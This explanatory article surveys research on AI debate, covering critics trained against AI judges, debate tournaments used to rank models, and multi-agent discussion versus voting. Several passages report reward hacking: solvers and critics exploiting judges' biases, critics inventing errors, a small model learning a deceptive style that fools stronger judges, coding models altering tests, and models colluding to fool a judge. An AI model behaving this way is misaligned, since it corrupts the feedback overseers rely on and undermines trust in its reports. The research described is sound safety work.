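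Nobody knows whether judges would do even that well on open questions. If a debate on an open question moves people from 40% to 57% in favour of one answer, that answer may be true, or it may be easier to defend in 300 words. A fairer test would use disputes that once divided experts but have since been settled, and give the debaters only the evidence available at the time. This is difficult with AI debaters, because most were trained on text that reveals how the dispute ended. Researchers would need models trained only on older text, or disputes that an experiment will soon settle.

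## What happens when AI models are trained to win debates?

Training a model against a judge can teach it to fool the judge. In the largest experiment so far, adding a critic mostly prevented this. Other experiments also showed that a critic can improve a model's answers, but their results differ on whether the critic needs training too and whether the judge stays reliable.

### Why training is a harder test

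A one-off debate shows how a judge handles the arguments a model happens to write. In training, the model writes many arguments, the judge scores them, and arguments like the high-scoring ones become more common. Judge hacking can therefore develop from a weakness in the judge that the model's arguments very rarely exploit at first.

Suppose a judge spots every wrong solution except those containing a certain misleading phrase, which the model writes once in a thousand attempts. On 1,000 test solutions, the judge would look almost perfect. But in training, that one attempt earns a full reward for a wrong answer, so the model gradually uses the phrase more often. Once half the solutions contain it, the same judge makes many mistakes.

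*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this process in small models. Training first exploited the weakness with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced the misleading answer and how often the judge accepted it. Testing a judge in advance measures only the second rate. One judge scored 97.9% in such tests and another scored 93.3%, yet on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the other in only one. On easy problems it exploited neither. The researchers had first taught the model some misleading answers because it almost never produced them unprompted, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would discover such weaknesses by itself.

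### When one AI scores another

A program can score attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, but it can't check whether a research plan is sensible, and people are too slow to read millions of attempts. Developers can instead have an AI model score them, a method called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Its main problem is reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

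In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use today's models to score the next generation during training. In every set-up they tried, a single model trained on an AI judge's scores learned to hack the judge. They suspect that a model trained hard enough would find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. A critic might help because it improves along with the model and can point out tricks the judge would miss.

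### The first trained debaters

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, in a project by Ansh Radhakrishnan. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story the judge couldn't read, and training rewarded the argument the judge preferred. The judge, also based on Claude 2, learned at the same time from questions with known answers. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over weaker and stronger debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. More skilful debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

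In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a link between a model's skill at debate and the judge's accuracy. They left the judge unchanged and trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself (*self-play*). At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the version that tended to leave the judge more confident in its side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points.

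Training also made consultants more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, whereas the consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated its earlier quotations. A second judge that was not used in training ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge did, but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants. Without an opponent, the consultants had apparently learned what worked on the judge used in training.

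Both experiments assigned answers to the debaters and measured the judge's accuracy. In the 2018 proposal, the judge is needed only during training, so it matters more whether the trained model gives better answers.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters:

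1. **Solution.** The solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem and explains its reasoning.
2. **Critique.** A copy of the same model reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. **Verdict.** A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. **Reward.** The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

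The judge was *frozen*, meaning training never changed it. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. During the debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one solver without a critic and another with rewards based on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
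|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Training on correct answers beat training without a critic by 4.7 points, and adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap, a modest gain of about two points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but acknowledge that their method overstates certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They did four training runs with a critic, three without and only one trained on correct answers.

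They consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. On a task without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Slower learning might explain part of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Even so, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held up for the rest, so the solver had time to start hacking. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would make a fairer comparison.

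### How they measured the judge

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then:

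MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them correct both before and after hacking:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
| After hacking | 67 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.91 | 73% | 0.25 |

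The solver's reward rises by almost a third although it solves no more problems. The judge is 73% accurate, but it would get 70% by accepting every answer, so the fall in MCC shows the problem more clearly.

In the DeepMind experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the solver learned to add material that influenced the judge but didn't help solve the problem. Thirty percent of the way through training, one such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took unjustified shortcuts but didn't develop the same tactics, and the judge continued to check the reasoning step by step.

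### Does the critic have to be honest?

The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A version instructed simply to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

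The same thing happened, with a better result, when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore the instruction and reached roughly the usual peak accuracy. This is a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than dishonesty learned in training.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the ideal critic to a motivated defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. The actual critic found real gaps in solutions, but fell short of this ideal because it also relied on emphatic language and trivial objections.

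The judge may be part of the problem. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic and used the correct answers to reward it. It learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

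### Why critiques had to be short

In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. It was exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

A critic that always wins also removes the solver's training signal. If the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the reward strongly favors correct solutions. If long critiques persuade the judge to reject everything, correct and wrong solutions both get no reward, so training no longer pushes the solver toward correct ones.

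The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The solver's first answer had no such limit. All three limits worked about equally well, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

A critic may need more than the 150 words allowed to explain a subtle error. A judge might then accept a flawed solution because the critic ran out of space, much as a tournament team can lose because it ran out of time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

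### An extra round for a weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver very quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critique alone.

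The stronger judge gained nothing from the extra speech. This may be because a judge who can already check a critique doesn't need a reply to it. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that later speeches hardly changed verdicts in debates without training.

The extra speech didn't make the debaters more honest. The critic regularly invented errors, and the solver responded with accusations and emphasis. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both, perhaps because the solver's reply gave it a reason to doubt the invented errors.

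### Why do other experiments disagree?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on MATH, a set of easier competition problems. In that experiment, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, unfounded criticism, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver only needs correct solutions to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right about 84 of the 100. If a hostile critic lowers those acceptance rates to 40% and 10%, the judge is right about only 55, but a correct solution is now four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, up from three times.

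Several differences could explain why the judge held up better at DeepMind. The solver in the MATH experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model, so both the solver and the critic had more to learn. DeepMind's critics also had to be much briefer. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

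The research group Arcadia Alignment found that a critic helps but making it more persuasive adds little. The group simulated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then giving more weight to those that did best with the judge. Roughly speaking, the solver submitted the most successful of ten solutions, and the critic could do the same with its critiques.

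On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, and adding the solver's reply helped further. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a reply made the answers worse. In all three areas, choosing the most effective critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging critique.

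This conflicts with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which an untrained critic did no better than having no critic at all. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. There are at least three possible reasons for the difference:

- **Selection only finds what the model already writes.** Training can gradually produce tactics that the original model would almost never have tried, and an untrained critic may have no answer to them.
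- **Selection treats each question separately.** Training can spread a trick that works on one problem to thousands of others. DeepMind's runs with less data suggested that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.
- **Arcadia's experiment was small.** The main analysis used 28 questions, and the estimates became less precise as selection grew stronger, so it could have missed a modest benefit from better critics.

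Arcadia's debaters also couldn't reason privately before writing. Some critics listed several false errors before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic might need to try several inputs before finding one that breaks a program, and with private reasoning it could show the judge only that one.

### What mathematics leaves untested

A mathematics problem has one correct final answer, which makes reward hacking easy to measure and gives an honest debater something definite to point to. Developers most need AI judges for tasks without such an answer, like evaluating open-ended research or deciding whether code will be easy to maintain. On those tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

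The mathematics task may have been unusually hard for debate, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. If a critic correctly shows that the third step of a solution is invalid, the solver may still have reached the right answer by luck, so the judge has to work out the answer independently. Finding the bad step could be enough on a task where the reasoning itself matters.

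Success is also hard to measure without known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the correct answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a small judge and evaluated it with a much larger one. The model learned a deceptive way of responding that earned high scores from the larger judge as well. With GPT-4.1 as judge, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test. A stronger judge's approval can therefore be misleading, though the experiment had no critic and doesn't show that debate would fail there.

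The DeepMind experiment also didn't test whether debate makes models less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect debate to help indirectly. A coding model, for example, might learn to alter the tests it is supposed to pass, and if training rewards this often enough, the model may become willing to break rules more generally. A critic that exposed the altered tests could stop training from rewarding the behaviour.

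Debate requires a critic trying to win. Two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose beginning debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, and using rewards that discourage them from starting to collude.

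## Can debates be used to rank AI models?

Debates can rank AI models by how well they argue, and in one direct comparison the resulting ranking was close to one based on correct answers. But a model can rank high by appealing to the judge's preferences or by defending false answers well, so a high rating alone doesn't show that a model is accurate or honest.

Ranking models is a different task from finding the right answer to a question. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures the two separately. A model's *win rate* is the share of debates it wins against another model, averaged over both sides. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge picks the correct answer when a model debates a copy of itself. If one model beats another in every debate, whichever side it argues, the judge has ranked the two models perfectly but chosen the wrong answer half the time.

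### How a tournament between models works

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, turned exam questions into debates. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and removed the answer options. Each debate had four steps:

1. One model receives the official answer and defends it.
2. The other learns only that this answer is supposedly wrong, and has to propose and defend an alternative.
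3. A judge, GPT-4o, reads the debate without knowing which answer is official. It names a winner or asks for another round, up to a limit of five. If there is still no winner, the defender wins.
4. The models swap roles and debate the question again.

Eleven models each debated all the others in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates, or 1,000 per model. Other tournaments use motions without a correct answer, such as the moral dilemmas in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

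When every model has met every other, organisers can simply count wins. Otherwise they need a rating that allows for the strength of the opponents. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each model *i* has a strength θᵢ, and its chance of beating model *j* is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results. If A beats B in 75% of debates, their strengths differ by about 1.1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if A and C have never debated each other. The better-known *Elo* system, which comes from chess, updates the ratings after each result, so the order of the debates can affect the ratings.

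These ratings reduce a model's skill to one number. They would mislead if model A usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. Cao and Zhao found only one slight case of this among their 55 pairs of models.

A ranking also needs enough debates. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), which describes a tournament in Chinese, estimates that a new model's rank becomes fairly stable after about 15. That may be enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but closely matched models need many more, because a model that wins half its debates in the long run could easily win anywhere from 4 to 11 out of 15.

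### How the judge and the motions affect a rating

Suppose two models debate 50 motions twice, switching sides the second time. Model K knows more, and model L writes longer speeches. On 20 motions, one side is so much easier to argue that it always wins, so each model wins one debate per motion. Another 10 motions depend on a fact that only K knows, and K wins both debates on each. The last 20 are about values, and the judge, who likes long speeches, gives both debates on each to L. In total, K wins 40 debates and L wins 60.

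| Tournament | K's wins | L's wins |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 60 |
| 20 motions about facts and 10 about values | 60 | 40 |
| Original motions, but the judge likes short speeches | 80 | 20 |
| All 50 motions lopsided | 50 | 50 |

K's knowledge is the same in every row. Swapping sides stops either model from gaining by arguing the easier side more often, but it can't make a lopsided motion informative.

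Lopsided motions are common, and Carro and colleagues' moral dilemmas included many of them. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) describes one of the first tournaments of this kind, with GPT-4 as the judge. The largest Llama 2 model won 9 of 25 topics against the smallest, which won none. The other 16 topics had no winner, although the larger model had ten times as many parameters.

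AI judges also differ in their preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change the ranking even if the speeches stayed the same.

People and AI judges may also rank debaters differently. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4-Turbo an Elo rating of 141, one of Claude 2.1 a rating of 79, and one of GPT-3.5 a rating of −60. With human judges, the Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debaters performed about equally well, despite the 139-point gap between their ratings.

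Human judges have biases of their own. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people judging debates without a planted bias chose the correct side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second. These figures come from only 72 judgements, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. A tournament can cancel out this bias by having each model speak first equally often, but that doesn't correct for a preference for long speeches, because one model may write longer speeches on either side.

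Combining many judges' votes into one ranking hides their disagreements. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models. In one group of voters, 40% consider model *f* the best and 60% consider it the worst. In another, every voter puts it fourth. The Bradley–Terry ranking is the same for both groups, with *f* last. A developer choosing a model for the 40% who prefer *f* would want to know which group had voted.

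### Do AI judges rate speeches as people do?

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared how AI judges and people rated single debate speeches. They had 23 AI models rate 631 opening speeches, each of which had been rated by 15 people. They did not ask the judges to pick a debate's winner, which they argue is a coarse measure because it hides how good each speech was.

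The larger models came close to individual human raters in some respects, but overall they tended to give lower scores than people did and to put larger gaps between better and worse speeches.

Neither difference has to change a ranking. If people give three speeches average scores of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.0, and an AI judge gives them 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4, the AI's scores are lower and the gaps between them are twice as large, but the order is the same. The larger gaps matter if someone treats them as differences in quality or compares an AI judge's score with a person's.

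The experiment supports using large models to estimate how people would rate a speech. It is weaker evidence for using them to judge a whole debate, because it used opening speeches, which contain no replies to an opponent. The human ratings also measure how good a speech seemed, so a speech that is wrong can still be rated excellent.

### Do better debaters know more?

Cao and Zhao could test this because their questions had official answers. They compared each model's debate wins with its accuracy when it answered the same 50 questions alone:

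| Model | Correct answers | Debates won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

The accuracy and debate rankings have a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Most models moved by one or two places. Some of that movement is probably luck, because there were only 50 questions and DeepSeek V3 answered just one more correctly than GPT-4o. Mixtral 8×7B moved the most, from tenth in accuracy to seventh in debate.

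Changing the judge also had little effect on the ranking. In a smaller tournament with four debaters, six of seven judges produced the same ranking, even though one of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, was weaker than some of the debaters. The seventh, Mistral 7B, kept failing to give its verdict in the required form, so the software awarded nearly every debate to the defender. Because the models had swapped roles, all four finished with 149 to 151 wins out of 300. Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini each judged a tournament in which they also debated, and neither gave itself noticeably more wins than GPT-4o gave it.

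Cao and Zhao hoped that debate would expose models that had memorised a test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%, but its debating didn't improve. It won 46% of its debates against the original version, and 16% against DeepSeek V3, compared with 17% before. These small declines could be chance, but if the model's ability had really improved as much as its accuracy, it should have won noticeably more debates. The experiment somewhat favoured debate, though, because the defender is given the official answer anyway and gains little from having memorised it.

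One result shows why a good ranking can come from bad verdicts. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates. Cao and Zhao rightly take this as evidence that their method separates strong models from weak ones. But GPT-4o, the judge, sided against the official answer in 90% of those debates, although it could answer 72% of the questions correctly by itself.

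### Why a weak judge can still produce a good ranking

A ranking combines thousands of verdicts, so it can be accurate even when individual verdicts are not. If a judge prefers the more accurate model's answer only 55% of the time, that model still has about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000 independent comparisons.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found this pattern in a larger study that used plain answers instead of debates. An AI judge saw two models' answers to the same question and chose the one it thought more likely to be correct. On four of five tests, the Bradley–Terry ranking built from these choices misordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs, compared with a ranking by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that the judge found hard, it misordered 20% of pairs. When the same judge instead marked each answer right or wrong, the resulting ranking misordered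 38%.

In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose between them on other features. Even these comparisons favoured the more accurate models, partly because some answers kept repeating themselves after reaching a conclusion. Remeli and Hardt found that this repetition could change the judge's preference for one answer over another from 81% to 29%.

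If weaker models repeat themselves more, a judge who dislikes repetition will rank models roughly by accuracy without checking any facts. The ranking will stop reflecting accuracy if a developer removes the repetition but leaves the errors. It is reassuring that correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own family of models hardly changed the rankings. But none of the models answering the questions had been trained to win over this judge. After such training, high scores may no longer indicate accuracy. The small Llama model, for example, learned a deceptive way to earn high scores from stronger judges.

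### What a win record can't show

A debate rating is a reasonable measure of how well a model builds a case, finds weaknesses in its opponent's case and stays consistent when challenged. An ordinary test with one answer per question measures none of these directly. The rating is more useful when it is broken into separate scores. Cao and Zhao counted wins as defender and as challenger separately, and Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, in *This House Debates AI*, asked people to rate debaters on 11 dimensions as well as choose a winner.

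Ratings from debates with assigned sides are a poor measure of honesty. If models debate each question twice, swapping sides, a model that always knows the correct answer and concedes whenever it has to defend a false one will concede half its debates, so it can't win more than 50%. A model with the same knowledge that bluffs well could win nearly all of its debates and get a higher rating despite being less honest.

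Letting models choose their answers would remove this penalty, but then two models that agree would have nothing to debate. If they disagree, the one with the false answer may still win. A developer therefore needs to test accuracy on questions with known answers, and honesty in situations where a model would gain by saying something it doesn't believe.

### When models discuss instead of compete

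Researchers also use the name *multi-agent debate* for a cooperative procedure in which several models, often copies of the same model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they usually vote on a final answer. The goal is to improve the joint answer, so the procedure doesn't rank the models or test whether a judge can catch a lie.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether the discussion adds anything to the vote. They gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions and compared several forms of discussion with an immediate majority vote:

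| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of discussion, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same form, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Discussion usually beat a single copy of a model, but voting alone did better than discussion and required far fewer responses. For Qwen, the advantage of voting came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best discussion format scored 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. A larger Qwen model also did about equally well with either procedure.

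Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy counts the others' answers as evidence. Suppose a copy starts with six marks for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers and adds a mark for each. If the others are also right 60% of the time, it will add, on average, three marks for the right answer and two for the wrong one, giving nine out of fifteen, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may raise or lower the copy's belief in the right answer, but that belief stays the same on average, a property that mathematicians call a *martingale*.

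Voting raises accuracy. If five copies of a model are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority answer is right about 68% of the time. Discussion can reduce this benefit by making the copies' mistakes more alike. If all five repeated one randomly chosen copy's answer, their vote would be right only 60% of the time.

The argument assumes that a good reason has no more influence than a bad one. That wasn't true of the people solving the card puzzle in Moshman and Geil's experiment, where a correct explanation won over the rest of the group. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory, by Hu and colleagues, that gives conditions under which discussion beats the first vote. So the martingale result shows only that discussion has to favour correct answers in some way before it can help on average. In Choi and colleagues'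 experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

They also tested what would happen if a copy that had found the right answer never gave it up. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, well above its score with voting. Nobody can use this method on a real question, because it requires knowing the answer. A practical substitute, in which copies sometimes adopted the majority's answer, reached about 76%, slightly below a plain vote.

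Other experiments found exceptions. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, raised the accuracy of discussion on medical questions to 84%, compared with 82% for a vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that ending a discussion with a vote worked better on reasoning tasks, while requiring agreement worked slightly better on factual knowledge. Adding participants improved results, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote made them worse. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), the strongest participant largely sets the limit on how well a group can do, and weak groups often agree too early.

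*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made a fairer comparison by matching a three-round discussion among three copies of a model with a vote among nine answers. Most models scored close to 100% on its mathematics problems either way. Of the others, Phi-4-mini scored far higher with discussion (96%) than with voting (67%), while Mistral 7B scored lower with discussion (9%) than with voting (18%). A developer would have to test both methods on their own model and task.

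Voting also requires answers that can match, and five summaries of a news article will not match. Choi and colleagues tried discussion on news summaries too. The best copy of the model scored 27.6 alone and 28.3 after three rounds of discussion, on a 100-point measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference version.
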